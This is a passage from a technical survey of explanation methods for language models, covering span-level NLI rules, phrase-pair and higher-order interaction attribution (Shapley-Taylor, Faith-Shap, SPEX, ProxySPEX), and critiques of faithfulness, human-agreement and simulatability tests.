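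The final answer follows from fixed rules. If any span has a contradiction score above 0.5, the answer is contradiction. Otherwise, if any span has a neutral score above 0.5, the answer is neutral, and if none does, the answer is entailment. These rules resemble those in SpanEx, but here they determine the model's output. If "Two men" is the only span above the contradiction threshold, users can be certain that this span caused the answer.

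SNLI has labels for sentence pairs but not for spans, so Stacey and colleagues used the same logic in training. Part of the loss for each detector is

$$\left(\max_i a_i - y\right)^2,$$

where a_i is the detector's score for span i, and y is 1 if the example should contain a span of that kind and 0 if it shouldn't. For an entailment example, this pushes even the highest score towards 0. For a contradiction, it pushes the highest contradiction score towards 1, without specifying which span it should belong to. They don't train the neutral detector on contradictions, because a contradictory hypothesis may or may not also contain unsupported information.

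This design lowers accuracy only slightly. SLR-NLI classified 90.33% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 90.77% for an ordinary BERT model. Earlier systems based on logical rules had reached between 81.2% and 87.8%.

Stacey and colleagues also compared the model's decisions about spans with the words that people had highlighted as important in the hypothesis. When a span contained all the highlighted words, the model gave it the same label as the sentence pair in 84.75% of cases. The model initially relied too much on the longer spans. Hiding these in 10% of the training examples raised the figure to 87.91%, almost as high as the 88.29% it reached after training on the human highlights.

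The forced division into spans also helped when there was little training data. With 1,000 SNLI examples and the human highlights, accuracy on MNLI, a more varied dataset, was 55% to 57%, compared with 48% to 49% for ordinary BERT. But the design didn't help on HANS, whose sentence pairs use nearly the same words, such as the premise "the doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "the doctor paid the actor". Judging smaller pieces separately provides no benefit here because the meaning depends on how the words fit together.

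SLR-NLI shows which hypothesis span caused the answer but not which premise phrase it conflicts with. If "men" is the only visible word in the hypothesis, model A finds a contradiction with "women" and model B finds one with "running". If only "walking" is visible, each model again finds a contradiction. An explanation in the style of SLR-NLI would therefore mark "men" and "walking" for both models, just as a highlight does. However, an ordinary highlight of the premise would reveal the difference if it were computed separately for each hypothesis span, because the hypothesis span would then be fixed.

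Each span decision also comes from an ordinary neural network and can be wrong for hidden reasons. For example, the model sometimes assumed that a person of unspecified gender in the premise was a man. SLR-NLI makes such errors easier to notice because users can see that the decision involved the span "a man". Stacey and colleagues designed it for hypotheses of about one sentence and don't expect it to work well on longer ones without changes.

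An earlier system, which Wu and others published in 2021, classifies each hypothesis span together with a corresponding span from the premise. But the classifier also receives both complete texts, so its decision about "two men" and "two women" could depend on other parts of those texts. The system's accuracy on SNLI was 84.53%, about six points below ordinary BERT.

*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) instead extracts spans that represent separate facts and classifies each one as entailing, contradicting or neutral toward the hypothesis as a whole. In the running example, such a model could mark "two women" as contradicting the hypothesis, but it would not show that the conflict is with "two men" rather than "walking".

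### What has changed since 2023

Researchers have replaced the raw attention weights in the extraction method with other token-pair scores. Sun and colleagues used Bivariate Shapley and layer-by-layer attention attribution as well as attention. They also average the token scores within each phrase pair instead of adding them, as does *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024), which uses phrase pairs to guide written explanations.

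Switching between summing and averaging link weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose "two women" and "two men" have four token links with weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, while "running" and "walking" have a single link of 0.8. The sums are 1.6 and 0.8, so the longer pair ranks first. The averages are 0.4 and 0.8, so the shorter pair ranks first. Summing favours long phrases even if most of their words contribute little, while averaging penalises phrases for including words such as "two" or "are", even though these words may make them readable.

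Extraction has also moved beyond one premise and one hypothesis. CLUE, a system for explaining uncertainty in fact-checking, extracts phrase pairs from a claim and several pieces of evidence and identifies whether the phrases in each pair agree or conflict. This addresses two gaps in the 2023 method. But Sun reports in the 2026 thesis that incomplete phrases are still a problem and can end up in the written explanations.

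The human annotations have changed less. Sun and colleagues still used those for SNLI and FEVER, which they described as the only datasets with human explanations of this kind. Researchers who want to compare extracted pairs with human ones are therefore mostly limited to short English texts annotated by people who already knew the answer.

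## Combinations of three or more parts

Some answers depend on more than two phrases at once, so even a correct list of phrase pairs can leave out how a model reached its answer. Suppose a model has to name the country where the director of the film *Glass Harbour* was born, and a long document contains these three sentences, far apart:

- "Ana Lund directed *Glass Harbour*."
- "Ana Lund was born in Velmar."
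- "Velmar is a town in Norway."

The film, the director and the town don't exist, so a model can't answer from memory. Let f be 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the model needs all three sentences, the interaction between any two is 0 when the third is hidden and 1 when it is visible. A pairwise explanation averages over these two cases and shows three equally strong pairs.

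A fact-checking model might instead accept a claim if any two of three sources confirm it. Its three pairs of sources are also equally strong, but one pair is enough. An explanation limited to pairs can give both models identical scores.

### The cost of trying every combination

The obvious remedy is to score larger groups as well, but their number grows very quickly.

| Order | Groups among 100 parts | Runs to measure one group in one context |
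|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 4 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 8 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 16 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 32 |

Different groups can share runs, and regression methods need fewer runs than the table suggests. But these methods still have to fit one number for every group. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, methods that list every group could reach order four only for inputs of up to 15 parts, order three for up to 31, and order two for up to 63.

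### Möbius coefficients

The interaction formula for pairs extends to groups of any size. The Möbius coefficient of a group S, also known as its Harsanyi dividend, is

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T).$$

For three parts i, j and k, this gives

$$f(ijk) - f(ij) - f(ik) - f(jk) + f(i) + f(j) + f(k) - f(\varnothing).$$

This is the third-order interaction, measured with the rest of the text hidden. Adding up the coefficients of all groups inside S, including the empty group, gives exactly f(S). The coefficients therefore describe the model's output on every masked version of the text, but there are as many coefficients as masked versions.

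The formulas for the toy models are already in this form. For example, Model C has a coefficient of 1 for each of its two matched pairs and −1 for all four words together. If x, y and z are the three sentences or sources, the model that needs all three has the formula xyz, so its only non-zero coefficient is 1 for the triple. The model that needs any two has the formula xy + xz + yz − 2xyz. When all three are visible, the pairs add up to 3, and the −2 reduces the output to the correct value of 1.

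Möbius coefficients have two practical weaknesses. The coefficient of a small group is computed only from texts in which nearly everything else is hidden. Random errors also accumulate. A coefficient of order five combines 32 scores, and if their errors are independent, its error is about 5.7 times that of a single score. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm for finding large Möbius coefficients failed in practice because it amplified noise in this way.

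### Dividing credit up to a chosen order

Scoring only groups up to a chosen size, such as two parts, keeps an explanation short. If the scores still have to add up to the model's output, the scores for these smaller groups must include the effects of larger ones.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, leave every Möbius coefficient below the chosen order unchanged. They divide each coefficient above it equally among the groups of the chosen order that it contains. At order two, a single part keeps its own coefficient, and a pair receives

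$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{a(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}.$$

A triple contains three pairs, so each pair gets a third of the triple's coefficient. The index resembles a Taylor series that stops early and puts the remainder in its last term.

Dhamdhere and colleagues used this index on QANet, a model that answers questions about a passage. In one example, it linked "percentage" in the question with "percent" in the passage. Earlier analyses of such models had found which question words mattered but not which passage words they matched. To save computation, they first selected a few influential words with a method such as Integrated Gradients, so a word that this step missed could not appear in any pair.

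Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the problem as a regression. They look for scores E_T, for groups of up to ℓ parts, whose sums come as close as possible to the model's output on all masked versions:

$$\min_E \sum_S \mu(S)\Bigl(f(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le \ell} E_T\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The fit must be exact for the full text and the fully masked text. With ℓ = 1, the solution is the ordinary Shapley values. The table shows the order-two results of both methods for the two models with three parts.

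| | All three needed | Any two enough |
|---|---|---|
| Output with one, two or three parts visible | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, each single part | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, each pair | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, each single part | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, each pair | 1/2 | 0 |

The Shapley-Taylor scores are identical for the two models. The Faith-Shap scores differ, and their total squared error over the masked versions is half that of Shapley-Taylor for both models. But Faith-Shap gives a negative score to sentences that have no effect on their own, and it gives the "any two" model the same scores as a model that adds 1/3 for each source. No method limited to pairs can avoid all such confusions, because three parts have eight masked versions and an explanation up to order two has only seven numbers (a constant, three single parts and three pairs).

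The two research groups disagree about what the lower-order scores should mean. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that a majority rule is "all about interaction", so its single parts should get zero. Tsai and colleagues respond with an example in which eleven people do a task that requires at least two. Each person adds 1 to the result and each pair subtracts 0.2, so the full group produces 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Every Shapley-Taylor score is then zero, while Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example. Faith-Shap is better for predicting what a model does when parts are removed. Shapley-Taylor is easier to interpret for single parts, because each score is the effect of showing that part alone.

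### How SPEX searches for combinations

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, finds influential groups without listing every possible group. It assumes that only a few groups, most of them small, have a large effect on the output. It chooses its masks so that it can identify these groups from the model's scores.

The method starts by writing the value function in Fourier form:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T).$$

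Each group T adds F(T) to the output when an even number of its parts is visible and subtracts it when the number is odd. For the product of "women" and "men", F is ¼ for the empty group, −¼ for each word and ¼ for the pair. The four terms add up to 1 if both words are visible and to 0 otherwise. Each F(T) is an average of the outputs for all masked versions, each with a plus or minus sign, so random errors tend to cancel.

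SPEX can't run the model on all 2^n versions, so it uses a small, structured selection. In the standard setting, a random scheme produces 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 sums, and each coefficient F(T) belongs to exactly one of them. If 100 coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero, about two thirds of the large ones will be the only large coefficient in their sum. With three independent schemes, about 97% will be the only large one in at least one sum.

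Such a sum gives the coefficient's size but not the group it belongs to. SPEX finds the group by repeating the runs with certain parts flipped, hiding them where they were visible and showing them where they were hidden. The sign of F(T) reverses if T contains an odd number of flipped parts. Flipping one part at a time would identify T, but an input of 1,000 parts would need 1,000 repetitions.

This takes much less computation if we number the words in binary, from 0001 to 1000 for the eight words of the running example. We first flip all words whose first digit is 1, then all whose second digit is 1, and so on. These four flips are enough to identify any single word, but not every pair. For example, the pair "women" (0010) and "men" (0110) reverses the same signs as the two occurrences of "two" (0001 and 0101).

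SPEX therefore takes its flips from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. The standard setting can identify groups of up to five parts and needs about 40 flips for a text of 100 parts, or 55 for 1,000. The code can also correct some signs that smaller coefficients in the same sum have reversed. But with the basic decoder, the wrong signs and the parts in the group must total no more than five. It can therefore correct three wrong signs for a pair but none for a group of five, which makes SPEX less reliable for larger groups. A more elaborate decoder reduces this problem by taking into account how clear each sign is.

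After SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other sums that contain it. This can leave another large coefficient alone in one of those sums, where SPEX can identify it too. The search continues until SPEX finds no more coefficients. The terms it found form the surrogate, and standard formulas convert them into Möbius coefficients, Shapley values or Faith-Shap scores.

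For 100 parts, SPEX takes 31,488 runs of the model (three schemes of 256 masks, each in 41 versions). For 1,000 parts it takes 43,008, only 37% more. SPEX would be pointless for the running example, whose eight words have only 256 masked versions.

### What SPEX found in long inputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question sets, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, while DROP questions require adding, counting or sorting information from a passage. The researchers treated each sentence as one part in HotpotQA and each word as one part in DROP. They used 10,000 random masks per text to measure faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate predicts.

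| Input | Best single-part scores | All groups up to order two | All groups up to order three | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | – | – | 0.87 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 |
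| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | – | 0.55 |

Kang and colleagues report a gain of up to 20% over single-part scores on large inputs. This matches the results for reviews of 64 to 127 words, but the gain is smaller for the longest texts. On HotpotQA, much of the improvement comes from pairs. For inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, adding pairs raises R² from 0.49 to 0.66, and adding triples raises it by only another 0.06. For the shortest inputs, triples add 0.14. On medium-length inputs, SPEX was slightly less accurate than methods that list every group of up to two or three parts. Its main advantage is that it still works when inputs are too long to list them all.

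The table omits SHAP, whose R² was often below zero. SHAP's scores have to add up to the output for the full text, but this test uses texts with about half of their parts hidden, so the low values are weak evidence of how well SHAP does what it was designed to do.

One HotpotQA example had 128 sentences, and human annotators had marked three of them as necessary for the answer. These three sentences formed the most important third-order interaction that SPEX found, out of 341,376 possible triples. The other third-order methods could not handle an input this long. The question about *Glass Harbour* requires the same kind of combination.

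The systematic comparison with human annotations is weaker evidence. Kang and colleagues took the ten most important groups in each explanation and measured the share of each group's sentences that annotators had marked. SPEX did better than third-order versions of Faith-Shap and a related index. But a group consisting of a single marked sentence gets a perfect score, so a method can do well without finding any correct combination. Sanchez and Yu (2026) make a related criticism in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, noting that the annotations are a flat set and so don't match the structure of the interactions. Their criticism carries some weight because Yu is also an author of SPEX. The comparison also measures plausibility rather than what the model used, since a model may answer correctly without using the marked sentences.

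### ProxySPEX

Running a large model tens of thousands of times for one explanation takes a lot of computation. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, replaces the coding scheme with gradient boosted trees. A decision tree splits masked texts by whether a certain word is visible, then splits each group by another word, and so on. Each path ends in a predicted score. Boosting combines many such trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones.

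ProxySPEX first runs the model on random masks and trains the trees to predict the scores. It then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly. If a tree splits on word i, and a group T has coefficient u in the branch where i is hidden and v in the branch where it is visible, the combined tree has

$$F(T) = \frac{u+v}{2}, \qquad F(T \cup \{i\}) = \frac{u-v}{2}.$$

ProxySPEX computes all the coefficients by working from the ends of the paths back to the first split. It keeps only the largest, and Butler and colleagues found that about 200 predicted the output as well as the full set. An optional last step improves the values of the kept coefficients with a regression on the original scores.

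ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same R². Total time fell less, about threefold for reviews with a small model and fivefold for images with captions, because training the trees also takes time. When Butler and colleagues removed the parts that each method ranked as most influential, the output changed over 20% more with ProxySPEX than with a linear method.

AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026), an overview by the researchers behind SPEX and ProxySPEX, discusses interactions between training examples and between components inside a model, as well as between words. Butler and colleagues switched off random sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep. The reduced models answered more history questions correctly than models whose heads were chosen by a linear method.

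### How much of the hierarchy comes from the Fourier form?

Butler and colleagues justify using trees by arguing that interactions in language models are hierarchical, meaning that important large groups usually contain important smaller ones. To measure this, they take the groups with the k largest Fourier coefficients. They remove one part at a time from each group, calculate what share of the resulting smaller groups is also among those k, and average the shares. The average was consistently above 80% for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images.

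This measure has a problem, because the Fourier form creates a hierarchy of its own. The product of d parts, which is 1 only if all d are visible, has the Fourier form

$$\prod_{i \in D} x_i = \frac{1}{2^d} \sum_{T \subseteq D} (-1)^{|T|}\,(-1)^{|S \cap T|},$$

where D is the set of these parts and x_i is 1 if part i is visible. Every subset of D has a coefficient of the same size, 1/2^d. The model that needs all three sentences about *Glass Harbour* therefore has eight coefficients of size 1/8. It scores 100% on the hierarchy measure, although one or two of the sentences have no effect without the rest.

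| | All three needed | Any two enough |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero Fourier coefficients | The constant, three single parts, three pairs and the triple | The constant, three single parts and the triple |
| Hierarchy measure | 100% | 80% |
| Non-zero Möbius coefficients | The triple | Three pairs and the triple |

A second problem is that an average over all coefficients can be high even if the interactions are not hierarchical at all. In Fourier form, the "any two" model's only interaction is the triple, and the three pairs inside it all have coefficients of zero. The model still scores 80% because the constant and the single parts automatically count as fully hierarchical, as long as the constant is on the list.

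Butler and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which requires that one can build up each group one part at a time without leaving the list. This was close to 100%, so most of the interactions don't resemble the triple in the "any two" model. But the "all three" model also scores 100%, as does any sum of products that share no parts, if the list includes all of their coefficients. The Fourier form alone could therefore produce all of the observed hierarchy, and the published figures don't show how much of it would remain in another form.

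One way to find out would be to convert the coefficients with the formula

$$a(T) = (-2)^{|T|} \sum_{S \supseteq T} F(S)$$

and measure the hierarchy again. Butler and colleagues give this formula but report the hierarchy only for Fourier coefficients. The conversion has problems too, because it multiplies errors in coefficients of order five by 32. A more direct test would take a triple that SPEX has found, hide two of its parts and measure the average effect of revealing the third while the rest of the text varies. If this effect is zero for each of the three parts, none of them matters without the others.

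The Fourier hierarchy is the relevant one for the algorithm. A tree usually splits on a part only if revealing it changes the average score. In the "all three" model, revealing one sentence raises the average from 0 to 1/4, because the other two are both visible in a quarter of the masks. The tree can therefore find the combination one sentence at a time. The evidence supports using trees, but not the stronger claim that large interactions in language models grow out of smaller ones.

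Trees work poorly when no single part has an effect on average. The earlier phrase "never fails" comes close to this, since either negative word alone makes the review negative, while both or neither leave it positive. If the effects were perfectly balanced, revealing "never" would leave the average score unchanged, and the tree would gain nothing by splitting on it. The balance is rarely perfect in real models, but Butler and colleagues found that trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten random groups of five parts that behaved this way.

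The hierarchy evidence also comes only from film reviews and captions, and only from surrogates with an R² above 0.9. It doesn't cover HotpotQA or DROP, where answers are more likely to depend on combining distant facts.

### Better estimates from the same masks

ProxySPEX returns the interactions in its trees, which can differ from those in the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP, which also trains trees on masked inputs but then estimates the interactions in the trees' remaining errors and adds them to the result. The paper also gives a faster way to extract interactions from deep trees. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX.

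The correction helps less for larger groups. For interactions among up to k of n parts, the bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks. With 100 parts, the number of masks should therefore be far above 10,000 for triples and 100 million for groups of five. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts and otherwise use the trees alone.

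Many of the datasets are tables of numbers, and for many of these the model being explained was a set of boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based method. For models without a special structure, the exact interactions could be calculated only for inputs of up to 25 parts. The results are good evidence for short inputs, but nobody can yet check individual interactions in a 1,000-word text against the exact values.

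### When few large effects turn out to be many

SPEX fails if too many groups matter. With 1,000 large coefficients instead of 100, each of the 256 sums would contain about four of them. Only about 2% of the coefficients would be alone in their sum in a given scheme, so the search would have few groups to start from.

A short list from SPEX may mean that it missed interactions, not that the model uses few. In film reviews, the average number of coefficients fell from 370 for texts of 8 to 15 words to 82 for texts of over 1,000 words, while R² fell from 1.00 to 0.71. SPEX probably found a smaller share of the interactions in long reviews, since long reviews are unlikely to involve fewer interactions than short ones. On DROP, the surrogate left between a third and half of the variation unexplained, so the explanation may omit important combinations.

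### Texts with half their words missing

SPEX and ProxySPEX show each part in about half of the masks. For a text of 100 words, about 96% of masks leave between 40 and 60 words visible, so the earlier concern about texts unlike the training data applies to nearly every run. Hiding whole sentences, as in HotpotQA, is less disruptive because the remaining sentences are intact.

Random masks also make large combinations hard to detect. All three sentences of a triple are visible in one mask out of eight, but ten necessary sentences are visible together in only one out of 1,024. Those ten sentences could fully determine the answer when the whole text is visible and still barely affect R². The finding that important interactions involve few parts is therefore partly a result of how researchers choose the masks. Faith-Shap gives more weight to nearly complete texts, but fitting it requires listing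 all the groups.

### Reading a fourth-order term

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a wrong answer. In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley threatens five people, and pulling a lever would divert it towards one other person. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever may cause physical strain. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

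SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores, meaning that they pushed the model away from the correct answer more than any other words. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the original puzzle too closely and responded to its typical words.

This is plausible, but the negative sign alone doesn't show that the four words together lowered the score. Model C has a fourth-order Möbius coefficient of −1 for "women", "men", "running" and "walking", although together they produce the model's highest possible score. The coefficient only corrects for counting two redundant contradictions twice. A negative fourth-order term in Fourier form raises the score when one or three of the four words are visible. To interpret such a term, a reader has to know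 which form it is in and the scores of up to 14 smaller groups of the same words. A simpler check would be to replace the four words with less familiar ones and see whether the model still gives the wrong answer.

Kang and colleagues did test the explanation for a second model, Llama 3.2 3B, by changing the puzzle. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, about the physical strain, even though that sentence gives an extra reason not to pull the lever. Removing the sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This result mainly supports the explanation's scores for single words, because removing a whole sentence doesn't show which words interacted.

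Sanchez and Yu conclude that complex combinations of words or phrases remain hard to interpret. They note that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets and haven't yet shown that its results can be used to improve a model's reasoning.

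## Tests that compare highlights with interaction explanations

For years, researchers mostly compared highlights with other highlights and pair explanations with other pair explanations, so it was unclear which kind works best. Sun and colleagues ran the same tests on single tokens, token pairs and span pairs. Span pairs did best on most of the tests, but few of the tests can detect whether an explanation pairs the right phrases.

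### One comparison for three kinds of explanation

Sun and colleagues started from three techniques for single tokens: Shapley values, attention weights and Integrated Gradients. For token pairs, they used the closest counterparts, which are Bivariate Shapley (averaging its two directions), attention between tokens, and layer-by-layer attention attribution. They then ran the Louvain step on each set of pair scores to get span pairs. They used all three techniques to explain BERT and BART (a transformer with separate parts for reading and writing), each trained on SNLI and on FEVER, for a total of 12 settings.

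Span pairs usually contain more words than single tokens, so Sun and colleagues matched the other explanations to the span pairs' word count. If the top span pair is "two women" with "two men", which has four words, the highlight includes its top four words, and the token-pair explanation includes as many pairs as it needs to reach four words.

*Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* shows why the three kinds of explanation should be equal in length. It didn't equalise their lengths, and span pairs had the highest comprehensiveness, at 4.82 against 3.81 for single tokens. But random span pairs scored 4.19 and random single tokens only 2.56, so span pairs improved on chance by about half as much as single tokens did.

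The table shows the results with equal lengths. The last three rows come from averaging or counting the detailed results of Sun and colleagues.

| | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most comprehensive | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Most sufficient | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Agreement with human-marked words below random baseline | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
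| Average entropy of the scores (lower is simpler) | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Average gain when a second model predicts the first (F1 points) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Highlights can do better than span pairs on removal tests, because part of each span pair often consists of words such as "two" and "are", which have little effect on the answer. Removing the four highlighted words "women", "running", "men" and "walking" leaves no contradiction, while removing the span pair "two women" and "two men" still leaves "are running" against "are walking". Sun and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness isn't always necessary, because people prefer explanations with few causes. That preference may make a short explanation more plausible, but it doesn't make the explanation more faithful.

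Single tokens beat random selection on both removal tests, but token pairs from attention attribution mostly did worse than random on comprehensiveness. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, both kinds of pairs struggled to beat the random baseline on sufficiency, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the longer inputs. This is awkward because fact-checking is one of the main tasks researchers developed pair explanations for.

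Highlights have problems of their own on newer models. *ICE* (2026) tested two highlight methods on models including Llama 3.1 8B. In 18 of 56 English settings that deleted words, the highlights won fewer than half of their comparisons. Most of these settings used gradient highlights, which gave the most importance to function words at the start of sentences.

**Agreement with people.** Sun and colleagues compared the explanations with human annotations, first by the words they contain and then by the pairs. In all 12 settings, span pairs matched the words people chose better than single tokens did. Much of this advantage comes from the form of the explanation, because a pair must include words from both texts, as the human annotations do. For BERT on FEVER, even random span pairs scored 67.5%, while the best single-token method scored 61.1%.

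Scores fell sharply when the test required the right pairs. The best span-pair result was 57.4%, for attention in BERT on SNLI, although the same explanations reached 78.3% when scored on words alone. Finding the relevant words is evidently easier than finding which ones people connect. Span pairs beat token pairs in every setting, but random span pairs also beat random token pairs. When each kind's random baseline was subtracted, span pairs were ahead in only 6 of the 12 settings.

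Human annotations are also an uncertain standard. *LiTEx* (2025) asked two people to highlight 201 examples from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. Their highlights overlapped by 0.889 with each other, on a scale where 1 means identical, but by only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original e-SNLI highlights. An explanation could therefore lose points for differences that also occur between careful annotators. Agreement with human annotations is also a poor measure of faithfulness. *ICE* found practically no correlation between the two for three models on e-SNLI.

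**Complexity.** An explanation is easier to take in if a few items clearly stand out. Sun and colleagues measure this by dividing each score by the total to get shares Pᵢ, then calculating the entropy −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ. The entropy is 0 if one item has the whole score and 2.08 if eight items have equal scores. Token-pair explanations were the most complex, and their entropy was higher than that of random scores in 8 of 12 settings.

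Low entropy is a weak sign that people will understand an explanation. A pair of ten-word phrases counts as one item, just like a pair of single words. A correct explanation can also have high entropy if the model uses many words equally. In model A, all four contradictory words matter equally, so the entropy is 1.39. A misleading highlight that marked only "women" would have an entropy of 0 and count as simpler.

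### What the removal tests reward

Both removal tests reduce an explanation to a set of words, so, like the test of the SpanEx annotations, they ignore which words the explanation pairs. An explanation of model A that wrongly pairs "women" with "walking" and "men" with "running" gets the same scores as the correct one, and so does a plain highlight of the four words.

Sun and colleagues average over several lengths, adding one pair at a time, so the first pair can affect the result. But with this averaging, comprehensiveness gives a better score to the wrong explanation for model A. Suppose the model answers "contradiction" whenever its output is at least 1.

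| First pair in the explanation | Output without the pair | Output with only the pair |
|---|---|---|
| "women" with "men" (correct) | 1, still a contradiction | 1, still a contradiction |
| "women" with "walking" (incorrect) | 0, answer changes | 0, answer changes |

Removing a correctly matched pair of words breaks only one comparison, but removing an incorrect pair, with one word from each comparison, breaks both. The incorrect pair therefore looks more comprehensive, while the correct pair looks more sufficient.

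In the experiments, span pairs showed the same pattern of high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. Part of the reason may be that the pairs identified separate comparisons, each enough for the answer. The published results are also consistent with simpler explanations, such as the extra words in the spans or errors in the Louvain step. Still, low comprehensiveness alone is weak evidence against a pair explanation when a text contains several independent reasons for the answer.

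Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their framework considers only the number of words and flattens the interactions. In the later thesis, Sun adds that removing text can take away useful context or produce unusual inputs. Sun therefore recommends treating each removal test as a check on one kind of dependence.

### Tests that check the pairing

A simple test of a pair is to remove its two parts separately and then together. If the parts act independently, the drop in the model's output from removing both equals the sum of the two separate drops. Any difference is the interaction described earlier, measured with all the other words visible. In model A, the interaction is 1 for a matched pair and 0 for a mismatched pair. The test takes only four runs of the model per pair, and all pairs can share the run on the intact text.

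The test can miss a comparison that has a backup. In model C, the interaction between "women" and "men" is 0 when "running" and "walking" are visible and 1 when they are hidden. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with the other pairs in the explanation hidden.

A test with random masks covers many such situations at once. Like the tests of SPEX, it turns each explanation into a formula and measures how much of the variation in the model's output the formula predicts. The table shows the scores for model A when each word is visible half of the time and each formula has the best possible weights.

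| Explanation of model A | Output with only the four words | Output without the four words | Variation predicted on random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Four single words | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Incorrect pairs | 2 | 0 | 44% |

The removal tests can't distinguish the three explanations, but tests with random masks rank them correctly. The random-mask tests also show that an explanation with the wrong pairs can be worse than a plain highlight, which includes no pairs.

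Applying this to real explanations requires an extra step, because many pair scores aren't measured in units of the model's output. An attention weight of 0.3, for example, doesn't mean a pair adds 0.3 to the logit. A researcher could fit one weight per listed pair on some masks and test the formula on others. A fair comparison would give every explanation the same number of fitted weights and include a version that keeps the same words but shuffles which ones are paired.

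### A second model in place of a person

Simulatability is meant to measure whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do. Sun and colleagues trained a second model, with the same architecture as the first, to predict the first model's answers. One version received only the original texts, and another also received explanations. They measured the benefit of the explanations as the difference between the two versions' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

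The explanations took two forms. In the main one, symbols in the text surround the important words or phrases and a number shows their rank, with both parts of a pair sharing the same number. In the other, the words or pairs are listed after the text.

The paper reports that span pairs helped most in 9 of 12 settings with symbols, although its tables show 10. Their largest gain was 7.9 F1 points, from 79.9 to 87.8, for BART on SNLI with Shapley-based scores, but single tokens gained 8.3 points in the same setting. When the explanations came after the text instead, span pairs still helped most in all 6 settings for BART, but in only 2 of 6 for BERT.

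These gains also can't come from showing how several phrases match up, because each explanation in the simulation test contained only the top span pair, with one phrase from each text. With only two phrases marked, the match is obvious, so a plain highlight of the same words would contain the same information. Span pairs may have helped because they chose better words, or because a model can process a whole phrase in one pair of symbols more easily than several separately ranked words. Testing whether the links help would require at least two pairs per explanation and a comparison version with the links shuffled.

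A second problem is that the simulator was given explanations for the test examples as well as the training examples. The choice of words in an explanation depends on the first model's answer and can reveal it, although Sun and colleagues consider this setup safe because the explanations contain only words from the input. Suppose a useless method marks the first word for every contradiction, the second for every neutral answer and the third for every entailment. A simulator could learn this code and predict every answer, even though the marked words would show a person nothing about the model's reasons.

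*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) explains that researchers use simulators mainly because studies with people are hard to run on a large scale. It warns that large language models used as simulators can bypass the explanations. A simulator that can solve the task may predict the first model's answers simply by answering correctly. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, simulators given no explanations already reached F1 scores between 73.4 and 84.7.

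Automated tests can also give conflicting results. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared a test in which a judge model reads explanations while making predictions with one in which a smaller student model learns from them during training. For highlights turned into sentences with a fixed template, the two tests' results were weakly or negatively correlated, so an explanation that helped the judge did not necessarily help the student.

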